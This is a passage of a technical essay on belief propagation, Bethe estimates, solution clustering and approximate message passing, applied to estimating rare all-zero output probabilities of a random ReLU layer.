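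These results support the cavity method, but they don't show that plain belief propagation counts well near the threshold. The predictions come from a more elaborate version of the method, designed for clustered solutions, and they concern only whether Z is zero. Similarly, Michel Talagrand's proof of Parisi's formula for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which Montanari recounts, concerns the free energy per spin, and so only the exponent of Z. Braunstein and Semerjian list rigorous confirmations of plain belief propagation's assumptions only for models with little frustration, such as ferromagnets and matchings.

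### Bounds at every size

Some guarantees hold for a single problem of any size. The best known concerns attractive models, in which constraints favour agreement between binary variables. Formally, each constraint's weight w must satisfy

w(x) w(y) ≤ w(x∧y) w(x∨y)

for any two settings x and y of its variables, where x∧y takes the smaller value in each position and x∨y the larger. Ruozzi (2012), in *The Bethe Partition Function of Log-supermodular Graphical Models*, proves that the Bethe estimate never exceeds Z in such a model, which settled a conjecture of Sudderth, Wainwright and Willsky.

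The proof uses graph covers, which are made by copying the factor graph several times and reconnecting the edges between copies. In the triangle from the previous section, all pairs must be equal, so Z = 2. Two copies can be reconnected into a ring of six variables, which also has 2 solutions. We take the square root, 1.41, to compare this with one triangle. With M copies joined into one ring, the M-th root is 2^(1/M), which falls towards 1, the Bethe estimate, as M grows. Ruozzi shows that for an attractive model, the M-th root for a cover with M copies is never more than the true Z.

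When constraints are not attractive, the Bethe estimate can err in either direction. In the triangle whose pairs must all differ, it was 1 when the true count was 0. Most network constraints are not attractive, so the lower bound does not apply to networks in general. For example, an AND gate allows inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with output 0. Taking the larger value in each position gives inputs (1, 1) with output 0, which the gate forbids.

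A second guarantee concerns the permanent. For an n × n table of non-negative numbers, the permanent adds up the products of entries over all ways to pair each row with a different column. If the entries are 0s and 1s that record which workers can do which jobs, it counts the ways to give every worker a different job. The Bethe estimate of the permanent comes from maximising a concave function, so an efficient algorithm can find it even if message passing would not converge. Leonid Gurvits proved that it is never too high. Anari and Rezaei (2018), in *A Tight Analysis of Bethe Approximation for Permanent*, proved that it is never too low by more than a factor of (√2)ⁿ. Together:

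Bethe ≤ permanent ≤ (√2)ⁿ × Bethe.

The Bethe estimate can be far below the true count. Suppose 100 workers and 100 jobs split into 50 separate groups, each with two workers who can do either of two jobs. Each group has 2 possible assignments, but the Bethe estimate is 1. All 50 groups together have 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, or about 10¹⁵, and the Bethe estimate is still 1. Its natural logarithm is therefore too low by about 0.35 per worker.

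If instead all 100 workers can do all 100 jobs, the Bethe estimate is only about 15 times too low. For this table, the factor grows roughly as √n, so the estimate has the right exponent, but its error is not bounded by a constant factor. The two cases have the same size and use the same method, and differ only in the structure of their short loops.

Two recent algorithms use this fact to improve the estimate. Narang and Perkins (2026), in *Structural Corrections to the Bethe Approximation of the Permanent*, look for nearly isolated groups of two rows and two columns. Each group has two possible pairings, with weights U and V. If the group is fully isolated, its true total is U + V but its Bethe estimate is only the larger of the two, so multiplying the estimate by 1 + min(U, V)/max(U, V) corrects it exactly. They prove that the Bethe estimate is exponentially better than its worst case unless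 many such groups are present, and that correcting them helps when they are. Anari (2026), in *Beyond the Bethe Approximation of the Permanent*, independently reaches a similar guarantee by treating some pairs of rows jointly. Both algorithms reduce the worst-case factor to cⁿ for some c below √2, but the guaranteed error is still exponential.

### Correcting for loops

In 2006, the physicists Michael Chertkov and Vladimir Chernyak found an exact formula for the error that loops cause. For binary variables at a fixed point of belief propagation,

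Z = Z_Bethe × (1 + Σ r(C)).

The sum runs over generalised loops C, which are sets of edges in the factor graph in which no node has exactly one edge. They include simple loops and groups of loops, whether separate or overlapping. For a simple loop, r(C) is the product of the correlations between neighbouring variables around the loop, calculated from the messages. A tree has no generalised loops, so the sum is zero and the Bethe estimate is exact.

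The ring from the previous section has one loop, and the correlation between neighbours is t, so r(C) = t^L and Z = 1 + t^L, as before. The formula also accounts for both triangles, where the Bethe estimate is 1. The correction doubles this to 2 if all pairs must be equal (t = 1) and reduces it to 0 if all pairs must differ (t = −1).

The AND circuit is a less symmetrical example. With a variable for each inner gate, belief propagation estimated that 7.531 inputs make the circuit output 0, when the true number is 7. The only loop passes through x₂ and the two inner gates. At the fixed point, x₂ has a correlation of 0.5485 with each gate, while the gates have a correlation of −0.2344 with each other, because they cannot both output 1. The correction is therefore

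r(C) = 0.5485 × (−0.2344) × 0.5485 = −0.0705,

and 7.531 × (1 − 0.0705) = 7.00.

This works well when the graph has one loop but badly when it has many. A formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses has a factor graph with 500 nodes and 1,200 edges. That graph has more than 2⁷⁰⁰ generalised loops, so the full series has far more terms than the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments it was supposed to replace. Some terms are positive and others negative, so adding only the shortest loops may not improve the estimate.

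The series helps explain when the Bethe estimate is right up to a constant factor. In a large random graph with three neighbours per node, the expected number of loops of length L is about 2^L/(2L). If every edge has the soft equality constraint from the ring, each such loop adds about t^L to ln Z. At t = 0.3, the contributions from all lengths sum to about 0.07, so the Bethe estimate is typically about 7% too low, however large the graph is. At t = 0.5, the loops of length L together add about 1/(2L), and the sum over all lengths diverges.

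Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss developed generalised belief propagation, which passes messages between overlapping groups of variables and handles the loops inside each group exactly. In the previous section's example of 25 separate groups of four nodes, treating each group as a unit would give the correct count of 5²⁵. However, the computation grows exponentially with group size, and a group of 20 binary variables already has about a million settings. Long loops that pass through many groups can still cause errors.

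### Tests on real formulas

Formulas from practical applications can have many short loops, unlike random problems, which have few. In *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) report that belief propagation generally fails to converge when counting the solutions of such formulas. They attribute this to complex logical constraints and settings with zero probability. A common remedy is damping, which moves each message only part of the way to its new value.

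Kuck and colleagues replaced damping with a small neural network that learns to adjust the messages. For counting, they also replaced the Bethe formula with a learned one. They trained the system on formulas whose exact counts they knew, and compared it with ApproxMC3 and F2, two programs that estimate counts by adding random constraints. ApproxMC3 guarantees its accuracy with high probability, while F2 runs faster but lacks that guarantee. The table shows typical (root-mean-square) errors in ln Z and the share of problems that the other programs finished within 5,000 seconds.

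| Type of formula | Learned belief propagation | F2 | ApproxMC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic networks ("or_50") | 0.30 | 2.4 (100%) | 0.07 (89%) |
| Grid networks ("90") | 2.18 | 12.4 (68%) | 0.03 (16%) |
| Problems from software and hardware logic ("blasted") | 4.24 | 2.4 (84%) | 0.04 (80%) |

Errors of 0.30 and 4.24 in ln Z correspond to factors of about 1.35 and 70 in the count. The learned method solved each diagnostic problem in under a second. But when Kuck and colleagues trained it on the easier logic problems and tested it on the harder ones, its error rose to 10.10, or a factor of more than 20,000. It also needs exact counts for similar problems as training data. An auditor would struggle to supply these for large networks, since the method is meant to avoid exact counting.

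Ordinary belief propagation was inaccurate even on small problems where it converged. Kuck and colleagues ran it on 50 spin models, each a 10 × 10 grid with attractive couplings. It failed to converge within 200 rounds on 6 of them. On the other 44, its typical error in ln Z was 7.20, compared with 0.97 for a learned version. An error of 7.20, or 0.072 per spin, changes Z by a factor of about 1,300.

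Kuck and colleagues' most relevant test for rare failures used random networks of 15 to 20 nodes divided into two communities. Belief propagation is good at working out which community each node probably belongs to, but they also checked its estimate of the probability of the less likely community, which was often extremely small. The estimate was sometimes right and sometimes wrong by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. These errors didn't change which community was more likely, but they would make the estimate useless to someone who needed the smaller probability.

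### How hard is counting?

Exact counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. A fast algorithm can decide whether a formula with two variables per clause has a solution, or whether workers can all be given different jobs. Counting the solutions exactly is #P-hard in both cases, the same kind of difficulty that Marzari and colleagues found for neural networks.

Some counts can still be approximated well. For the permanent, Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda found a randomised algorithm that reaches any chosen relative error ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Other counts are hard even to approximate. *Beyond Log-Supermodularity* (2013) notes that these include the counts for attractive models in general, so Ruozzi's lower bound must sometimes be loose, unless the Bethe estimate itself is hard to compute.

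Like the hardness results for neural networks, these concern the worst case and don't show how often hard problems arise. Random formulas show how much easier typical problems can be. According to Chen, Lonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Counting random k-SAT near the satisfiability threshold*, when each clause has k variables and no variable appears more than d times, fast algorithms can find solutions for d up to roughly 2^k, but approximate counting is intractable in the worst case from about 2^(k/2). For random formulas, they give an algorithm that counts solutions to within any chosen relative error at densities up to 2^k divided by a power of k, which is far beyond the worst-case barrier when k is large.

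Their proof makes part of the cavity argument rigorous. They compare a random formula with the same formula after removing one clause, and show that changing only about log n variables on average turns a random solution of one into a random solution of the other. These small, local changes make counting possible because Z equals 2ⁿ times a product with one factor per clause, where each factor is the probability that a random solution of the earlier clauses also satisfies that clause.

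The algorithm runs in polynomial time for fixed k and density, but the exponent of n increases with both. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) reduces the time for a related task, drawing a solution almost uniformly at random, to little more than n². Its theorem requires k to be at least 2²⁰, or about a million variables per clause, though He, Li and Yang did not try to optimise this number. These results show that accurate counting is possible in principle for large random problems, but they don't give a practical method for small k.

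They also concern sparse problems, in which each constraint involves a fixed number of variables, whereas each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every input. Chen and colleagues warn that in dense problems like this, counting solutions may be much harder than finding one. Their example is the symmetric binary perceptron, where the task is to set binary variables so that many random weighted sums stay within fixed limits. Fast algorithms can find solutions when there are few enough constraints, but two common classes of algorithms cannot draw random solutions at any constant ratio of constraints to variables.

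## What goes wrong when the solutions split into clusters?

Belief propagation works when distant parts of a problem are almost independent. As constraints accumulate, the solutions of a random problem can split into separate groups, called clusters. Distant variables are then no longer almost independent, because their values depend on which cluster the solution belongs to. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. The name comes from comparing random solutions, or replicas, of the same problem. All pairs of replicas are about equally similar when there is one cluster, but when there are several, two replicas from the same cluster are more alike than two from different clusters.

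Belief propagation can still give the right exponent for the number of solutions when they are spread over exponentially many clusters, but it overcounts when a few clusters hold nearly all of them.

### From one cluster to none

Random k-SAT goes through the whole sequence as α, the number of clauses per variable, gradually increases. A formula has n variables and αn random clauses with k variables each, so each variable appears in αk clauses on average, which is the density used in the previous section. Changing a few variables at a time is enough to explore a cluster, but reaching another cluster this way would take exponentially long.

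Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2008), in *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, used the cavity method to calculate where each change happens. For k = 4, the stages are:

- Below α = 9.38, one cluster holds almost all the solutions. Exponentially many small clusters exist by about 8.30, but their combined share is negligible.
- From 9.38 to 9.547, the solutions are spread over exponentially many clusters, each with an exponentially small share.
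- From 9.547 to 9.931, a few of the largest clusters hold almost all the solutions. The change at 9.547 is known as condensation.
- Above 9.931, there are almost never any solutions.

| Variables per clause | Clustering | Condensation | No solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.117 |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.37 |

For k = 3, clustering and condensation start together, so a few clusters dominate as soon as the solutions split.

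These numbers are predictions, and mathematicians have proved only parts of the theory behind them. *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem* proves that a clustered phase exists for k of at least 8. For k = 3, simulations in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) suggest that solutions disappear at 4.262 or below, slightly under the cavity value. That conclusion depends on an unproved assumption about how the results change with problem size, and no proof yet rules out either value.

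### A model with clusters that we can count

*Random subcubes as a toy model for constraint satisfaction problems* (Mora and Zdeborová, 2007) describes a model with clusters but no constraints. It has 2^((1−α)n) clusters, where α again acts as the density of constraints. In each cluster, every variable is independently frozen at 0 with probability p/2, frozen at 1 with probability p/2, or free with probability 1−p. Every setting of the free variables is a solution, so a cluster with 400 free variables contains 2⁴⁰⁰ solutions.

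Suppose n = 1,000, p = 0.6 and α = 0.7. Then there are 2³⁰⁰ clusters, each with 400 free variables on average. Clusters with more free variables than that are rarer, but each contains far more solutions.

| Free variables | Number of such clusters | Total solutions in them |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (most common) | about 2³⁰⁰ | about 2⁷⁰⁰ |
| 571 | about 2²¹⁴ | about 2⁷⁸⁵ |
| 719 (largest) | about 1 | about 2⁷¹⁹ |

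Nearly all the solutions are in clusters with about 571 free variables, which are neither the most common nor the largest.

To write this as a formula, let s be the fraction of variables that are free, and let 2^(nΣ(s)) be the number of clusters with that fraction. The function Σ(s) is called the complexity. Clusters of size s contain 2^(n(Σ(s)+s)) solutions in total, so we find the exponent of Z by maximising Σ(s) + s. We must only consider sizes for which Σ(s) is at least 0, because a negative value means that such clusters almost never exist. In this model,

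Σ(s) = 1 − α − D(s‖1−p),

where D(x‖y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1−x) log₂((1−x)/(1−y)). The D term measures how unlikely it is for a cluster to have a fraction s of free variables when the expected fraction is 1−p.

A quicker way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of clusters by their average size. Each frozen variable multiplies a cluster's size by 1 and each free one by 2, so the average factor per variable is 1.4. This gives the correct total, 2³⁰⁰ × 1.4¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁷⁸⁵.

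At α = 0.99, however, the quick method overestimates the number of solutions by a factor of about 2⁴⁵, or 35 trillion. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters, and the method gives 2¹⁰ × 1.4¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁴⁹⁵ solutions. The number of free variables in a cluster has a standard deviation of about 15, so the largest of the 1,024 clusters typically has about 450 free variables, and the true total is about 2⁴⁵⁰. Most of the average cluster size comes from clusters with about 571 free variables, which would appear in only about one in 2⁷⁶ problems of this kind. The annealed average was misleading for a typical network for the same reason.

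The formulas give clustering at α = log₂(2−p) ≈ 0.485, condensation at log₂(2−p) + p/(2−p) ≈ 0.914, and no solutions above α = 1. Below the clustering point, there are so many overlapping clusters that almost every assignment is a solution. Mora and Zdeborová show that the model's complexity function matches that of random k-SAT when k is large and α is close to the satisfiability threshold. In general, though, the clusters of k-SAT are more complicated, and some have no frozen variables.

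### One fixed point per cluster

In a real constraint problem, we can't list the clusters. The cavity method instead assumes that correlations fade with distance inside each cluster, so belief propagation would be accurate if restricted to that cluster. Each cluster then has its own belief propagation fixed point, and the Bethe formula evaluated at that point gives the cluster's size.

There may be exponentially many fixed points, so the method tracks how the message on each edge varies from cluster to cluster. It weights each cluster c by Z_c^m, where Z_c is the number of solutions in the cluster and m is the Parisi parameter. Clusters count in proportion to their size when m = 1 and equally when m = 0.

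The distribution of a message v then satisfies

P(v) ∝ the average, over incoming messages that produce v, of z^m,

where the incoming messages come from their own distributions. Here z is the factor that belief propagation discards when it rescales a message to add up to 1. It records how much that step multiplies the size of the cluster, so including z^m gives each cluster the right weight. This calculation is called one-step replica symmetry breaking.

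A version of the Bethe formula for these distributions gives

Φ(m) = (1/n) ln Σ_c Z_c^m ≈ the maximum over s of [Σ(s) + ms],

where s and Σ now use natural logarithms. Repeating the calculation for different values of m reveals the complexity function, since the maximum is at s = Φ′(m), and there Σ = Φ(m) − mΦ′(m). If Σ is not negative at m = 1, then Φ(1) is the free entropy. If it is negative, we lower m until Σ reaches 0, and the free entropy is the value of s at that point. Both cases amount to minimising Φ(m)/m over m between 0 and 1.

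In the subcube model, with logarithms to base 2, Φ(m) = 1 − α + log₂(p + (1−p)2^m). For p = 0.6 and α = 0.99, Φ(m)/m is 0.495 at m = 1 and has its minimum, 0.458, at m ≈ 0.34. This minimum is the correct exponent for very large n, but at n = 1,000 it gives 2⁴⁵⁸ solutions, still a few hundred times the typical 2⁴⁵⁰, because the largest of the 1,024 clusters is smaller than the large-n limit implies.

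### Why condensation is the breaking point

At m = 1, the average of each message over the clusters satisfies the ordinary belief-propagation equations. As Montanari and colleagues explain, Φ(1) therefore equals the exponent that the Bethe formula gives if we ignore the clusters. That exponent is the maximum of Σ(s) + s over all cluster sizes s, including those for which Σ is negative. Between clustering and condensation, clusters of the maximizing size exist, so the exponent is correct. After condensation, the formula includes clusters that almost never exist, so it overcounts.

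We can also see this from the correlations. Belief propagation needs the few former neighbours of a removed variable to be almost independent. Suppose there are 2²¹⁴ clusters, and each freezes the same two distant variables at random values. All four combinations are about equally common, so the two variables look independent. But if there are only two clusters, one with both variables frozen at 0 and the other with both at 1, the variables always agree.

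*Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, by Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues, defines the clustering and condensation transitions by how the variables are correlated. After clustering, knowing all the variables beyond some large distance from a given variable helps predict its value. After condensation, even the variables in a small random group are correlated with one another.

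One test of the idea used random 4-SAT formulas. Each run used belief propagation to estimate the variables' probabilities, chose the variable with the most lopsided estimate, drew its value from that estimate, simplified the formula and repeated. At α = 9.5 clauses per variable, between the clustering and condensation thresholds, about 40% of runs found a solution, similar to the rate at α = 9. At α = 9.7, past the condensation threshold, the method failed.

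For random k-SAT, the one-cluster formula can overestimate the true average exponent but not underestimate it. Montanari and colleagues note that rigorous results establish this for a version of the problem that gives broken clauses a small positive weight. The same holds for Φ(m)/m at any m between 0 and 1.

An overcount also makes solutions appear to persist past the true satisfiability threshold. *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (2013) notes that the one-cluster method cannot give that threshold precisely, and provides some of the first rigorous support for the one-step prediction. *The random K-satisfiability problem* lists two earlier estimates of the 3-SAT threshold, 4.48 and 4.396, both higher than the current value of 4.267.

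A small overcount per variable can make the total count far too high. Mora and Zdeborová's match between the two models implies that, at the satisfiability threshold, the one-cluster free entropy is too high by about (1 − ln 2)/2^(k+1) when k is large. If the formula is roughly right for k = 4, the error is 0.0096 per variable, which makes the count about 15,000 times too high for n = 1,000 variables.

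### Survey propagation

Tracking a whole distribution for every edge takes a lot of computation. The task is much simpler at m = 0, where all clusters count equally, because we only need to know whether each variable is frozen at 0, frozen at 1 or free in a given cluster.

A clause sends a "warning" to a variable if all its other variables are frozen at values that violate the clause, so that this variable must satisfy it. The survey η(a→i) is the share of clusters in which clause a sends variable i a warning. Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina, in *Survey propagation*, calculate it from the warnings that a's other variables receive from clauses other than a. For each such variable j, let

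- U_j be the probability that j receives warnings only towards the value that violates a,
- S_j be the probability that j receives warnings only towards the value that satisfies a,
- N_j be the probability that j receives no warnings.

Warnings in both directions would be a contradiction, so we exclude that case and rescale:

η(a→i) = the product over j of U_j / (U_j + S_j + N_j).

For example, suppose clause a has three variables, and each of the other two appears in two more clauses, one favouring each value. If all the incoming surveys are 1/2, then U_j, S_j and N_j are each 1/4. Both factors are therefore 1/3, and the new survey is 1/9.

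Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina point out in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method* that survey propagation is equivalent to belief propagation on variables with three values: 0, 1 and free. The matching Bethe formula therefore estimates the number of clusters with frozen variables. Mertens and colleagues predict that solutions disappear when the exponent of that number reaches 0, which gives them a threshold of 4.267 for 3-SAT. An auditor who wants the number of solutions would also need the sizes of the clusters. Montanari and colleagues show how to compute these with little extra computation for m = 0. However, the most common clusters may hold few of the solutions. In the first subcube example, they contain 2⁷⁰⁰ of the 2⁷⁸⁵ solutions.

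Survey propagation is much better at finding solutions. Braunstein and colleagues repeatedly ran it, fixed the variables with the strongest bias, and simplified the formula. Once all the surveys were zero, they ran an ordinary local search program on what remained. At α = 4.24, close to the 3-SAT threshold, fixing 0.125% of the remaining variables at a time solved 60% of 50 random formulas with 25,000 variables, 84% with 50,000 and 100% with 100,000. Fixing 4% at a time solved 22% of the largest formulas.

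According to *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability*, the procedure works up to about α = 4.252 on very large formulas. Above this, fixing variables leads to a smaller problem with negative complexity. In other problems, the gap between where the procedure fails and where solutions disappear can be much wider. Gamarnik and Sudan (2014), in *Performance of Survey Propagation guided decimation algorithm for the random NAE-K-SAT problem*, studied clauses that forbid their K entries from all being true or all being false. They proved that, for large K, the procedure fails above about (2^(K−1)/K) ln² K clauses per variable if the number of message rounds does not grow with the problem. This is a small fraction of the density at which solutions disappear.

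### Clusters within clusters

One-step replica symmetry breaking assumes that each cluster is internally simple. Sometimes clusters form groups, and those groups form larger groups, without end. This is full replica symmetry breaking, which occurs in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at low temperatures. The solutions are then arranged like species on a family tree, so for any three solutions, the two largest of the three distances between them are equal.

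Each extra level of replica symmetry breaking makes the calculation harder. The one-cluster method needs a pool of messages, one-step breaking needs a pool of pools, and two-step breaking needs a pool of pools of pools. Montanari and colleagues wrote in 2008 that full breaking was still poorly understood in sparse problems.

We can test whether another level is needed by slightly disturbing the messages and checking whether the disturbance grows. One example is a large random graph in which every variable has three neighbours and each edge favours equal or opposite values at random, with weight (1+t)/2 for the favoured case and (1−t)/2 for the other. Uniform messages are a fixed point, and crossing an edge multiplies a small disturbance by t or −t. After L steps, a message combines disturbances from 2^L places, each multiplied by t^L with a random sign. The signs partly cancel, so the total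 grows only as the square root of the number of terms, giving (√2 t)^L. The fixed point is therefore stable for t below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and unstable above it. Physicists call this an Almeida–Thouless instability, and the same condition is called Kesten–Stigum in work on trees.

For 3-SAT, the one-cluster solution becomes unstable at α ≈ 3.86, the same point where clustering and condensation begin. For 4-SAT, it becomes unstable only at about 10.2, when there are no solutions left. The stability test therefore does not detect condensation in 4-SAT, even though the count is wrong from 9.547 onward.

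The one-step solution can be unstable too. Mertens and colleagues found that their solution for 3-SAT is stable only between about 4.15 and 4.267 clauses per variable. This supports their prediction for the satisfiability threshold, but between 3.86 and 4.15 an accurate count may require more levels of clustering.

### Finding, sampling and counting

Clusters have different effects on finding one solution, drawing a random solution and counting all solutions. In XORSAT, for example, each constraint fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are 1. These constraints are linear equations, so Gaussian elimination can do all three tasks quickly, even when the solutions form exponentially many clusters. The clusters are all the same size, so condensation does not occur before the solutions disappear.

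For 4-SAT between 9.38 and 9.547 clauses per variable, the one-cluster formula gives the right exponent for the number of solutions, but a sampler that changes a few variables at a time would take exponentially long to visit all the clusters.

Computing the probabilities exactly would solve all three problems, but doing so is generally #P-complete. Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2009), in *On the cavity method for decimated random constraint satisfaction problems*, describe an ideal procedure that fixes variables one at a time, each according to its exact probability given the earlier choices. The result would be a uniformly random solution, and multiplying the probabilities would give 1/Z.

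Fixing variables can cause condensation, which is another drawback of using belief propagation for these probabilities. By Mora and Zdeborová's formula, the remaining problem in the subcube model with p = 0.6 and α = 0.7 condenses once half the variables are fixed. They expect ordinary belief propagation to miss this change and give wrong probabilities from then on. Applying the Bethe formula once to the original problem would avoid this error.

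*Sampling from Mean-Field Gibbs Measures via Diffusion Processes* (El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, 2023) proves a more general limit on sampling in spin glasses. It calls an algorithm stable if a small change in the couplings causes only a small change in its output. No stable algorithm can sample accurately, even if it may get a vanishing fraction of spins wrong, once replica symmetry breaks or the distribution shatters into exponentially many clusters. This is because a tiny change in the couplings then changes the true distribution much more than it can change a stable algorithm's output. Many standard methods are stable, but the theorem does not rule out accurate sampling by unstable ones.

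Shattering can start at a much lower inverse temperature than replica symmetry breaking. A higher inverse temperature gives more weight to arrangements that satisfy more couplings. In models where each interaction involves p spins, physicists predict that, for large p, shattering begins at an inverse temperature of about √(2 ln p / p), which is about 0.30 for p = 100, while replica symmetry breaks at about √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18.

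Recent progress has come at higher temperatures. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, replica symmetry breaks at an inverse temperature of 1, and samplers based on message passing work up to that point if a vanishing fraction of spins may be wrong. *Potential Hessian Ascent III* (Davies, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that can make ε, the largest error in the probability of any event, as small as desired at inverse temperatures up to 1/2. The previous limit for this stricter standard was about 0.295.

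However, rare events remain hard to measure with the new algorithm. Its running time grows as e^(O(1/ε)), and an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would need an ε below 10⁻⁹. The older methods work only up to 0.295, but their running time grows just with log(1/ε).

Changing the weights of the solutions can also move the clustering threshold. Researchers had hoped to make problems easier by linking several copies of a problem, which favours solutions with many others nearby. *Interacting Copies of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Angelini, Budzynski and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2025) tested this with two copies of a problem in which the five variables in each constraint must not all be equal. Linking the copies made clustering start earlier and reduced the range in which belief propagation converged. For a failure probability, the weights come from the input distribution D, so the same network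 could have clustered failures under one distribution and not under another.

### Which way the estimate errs

If the messages settle at an average over all the clusters, the estimate is right before condensation and too high afterwards. If they settle in one cluster instead, the estimate is too low because it leaves out all the others. In the subcube example with α = 0.7, a typical solution's cluster contains 2⁵⁷¹ of the 2⁷⁸⁵ solutions, so counting only that cluster would make the estimate about 10⁶⁴ times too low. An underestimate is more dangerous for an auditor than an overestimate, since it makes a network look safer than it is.

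| What happens | Error in the estimated probability | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages average over clusters after condensation | Too high | Negative complexity at m = 1, but often nothing in belief propagation itself |
| Messages settle in one of many clusters | Too low | Different starting messages give different estimates |
| The fixed point is unstable | Unpredictable | Messages keep changing, or small disturbances grow |
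| A count includes only the most common clusters | Too low | Larger clusters contain more solutions in total |

Restarting belief propagation from many different initial messages takes the least computation of these checks, but agreement between the runs does not rule out condensation. Checking the complexity requires the one-step calculation, which can also be wrong if the clusters contain smaller clusters.

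The proof that the one-cluster formula never undercounts applies to averages over random formulas, so it gives no guarantee for a particular network. If the subcube problem at α = 0.99 contained one of the extremely rare clusters with 571 free variables, the typical count of 2⁴⁵⁰ would be too low by a factor of 2¹²¹.

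## What do these methods say about a single random layer?

A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces every negative result with zero. Suppose the input x has n independent standard Gaussian components, and the layer has k neurons with weight vectors w₁ to w_k and no biases. Neuron a outputs zero exactly when w_a·x ≤ 0, so the whole layer outputs zeros exactly when all k inequalities hold. Each inequality confines x to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. As ARC notes, the probability of an all-zero output is therefore the volume of the intersection of these k half-spaces, measured as a share of all directions.

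An all-zero output is harmless in itself, but its probability is a good test case because it is small and mathematicians know a lot about it. If the k neurons were independent, the probability would be 2^(−k), which is below one in a billion for 30 neurons.

Physicists have studied the same volume since the late 1980s, with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. Elizabeth Gardner asked what fraction of all weight vectors would let a perceptron (a single artificial neuron) classify a list of random patterns correctly. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) explains that each pattern confines the weight vector to a half-space. For a random layer, the weights are random and the input is unknown, but the mathematics is identical.

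### From belief propagation to approximate message passing

Ordinary belief propagation is infeasible here, because every neuron depends on every input component. The simplified version that Lauditi and colleagues derive works when each variable has only a weak effect on each constraint. To apply it here, we flip the sign of each weight vector and rescale it, so that the weights F_ai have mean 0 and variance 1/n and constraint a becomes Σ_i F_ai x_i ≥ 0. The derivation then has four steps:

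1. From the point of view of x_i, the rest of the sum in constraint a has many small, almost independent terms. By the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian, with some mean ω and variance V. The message from a to x_i is therefore Φ((ω + F_ai x_i)/√V), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t.
2. F_ai is only about 1/√n, so the logarithm of this message is almost a quadratic function of x_i. The message is then proportional to exp(F_ai g x_i + F_ai² g′ x_i²/2), where g is the derivative of ln Φ(ω/√V) with respect to ω, and g′ is the derivative of g.
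3. Multiplying these messages by the Gaussian distribution of x_i gives another Gaussian, so a mean and a variance describe each message from a variable completely. This version, called reduced belief propagation, still needs separate numbers for every edge, and a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million edges.
4. The message from x_i to a leaves out a's own influence. Its mean is therefore slightly different from the overall mean m_i, by F_ai g_a V. Adding this up over all the inputs gives ω_a = Σ_i F_ai m_i − V g_a, which uses only one number per input and one per neuron.

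The last term, −V g_a, is the Onsager correction. The result is approximate message passing, which repeats these updates until they settle:

- ω_a = Σ_i F_ai m_i − V g_a, using g_a from the previous round
- g_a = φ(ω_a/√V) / (√V Φ(ω_a/√V)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density
- A = (1/n) Σ_a g_a (g_a + ω_a/V)
- m_i = (Σ_a F_ai g_a + A m_i) / (1 + A), and V = 1/(1 + A)

The first two rounds show what the Onsager correction does. For a large layer with k = n, every m_i starts at 0, V starts at 1 and there is no correction. Every g_a is then 0.798 and A is 0.637, so V falls to 0.611 and each m_i becomes 0.488 × Σ_a F_ai. In the second round, the other neurons contribute a random amount with a typical size of 0.488 to the sum Σ_i F_ai m_i. Neuron a's own effect on the m_i in the first round adds another 0.488, because its squared weights add up to 1. The Onsager term is 0.611 × 0.798 = 0.488,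 so it removes neuron a's own contribution exactly. Without it, every constraint would look easier to satisfy than it is.

Each round takes about as much computation as two passes through the layer.

### The typical volume

To estimate the probability p of an all-zero output, we put the fixed point into the Bethe formula. For a large random layer the edge terms average to zero. The constraint and variable terms give

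(1/n) ln p ≈ α E[ln Φ(u)] + ½ ln(1−q) + q/(2(1−q)),

where α = k/n, u = z√(q/(1−q)), and E averages over a standard Gaussian variable z. The number q solves

q = α(1−q) E[(φ(u)/Φ(u))²].

Physicists call this the replica-symmetric formula because it assumes a single cluster of solutions. In the perceptron literature, q is the typical overlap between two random solutions (*Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, 2025). Here, q is the cosine of the angle between two random inputs that both switch the layer off. Mathematicians have proved Gardner's predictions for this volume at zero margin and above, according to *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* (2023).

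At k = n, the equations give q ≈ 0.585 and (1/n) ln p ≈ −0.856. The annealed value, which is calculated from the average of p over random layers, is −ln 2 ≈ −0.693. That average is exactly 2^(−k) because all 2^k patterns of on and off neurons are equally likely on average. With 30 inputs and 30 neurons, the average is 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the formula gives about 7 × 10⁻¹² for a typical layer, about 130 times lower.

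The formula is meant for large n, but it works well even at n = k = 2. Two random half-planes overlap in a wedge whose share of the circle is uniformly distributed between 0 and ½, so the exact average of ln p is −1.693, compared with −1.712 from the formula.

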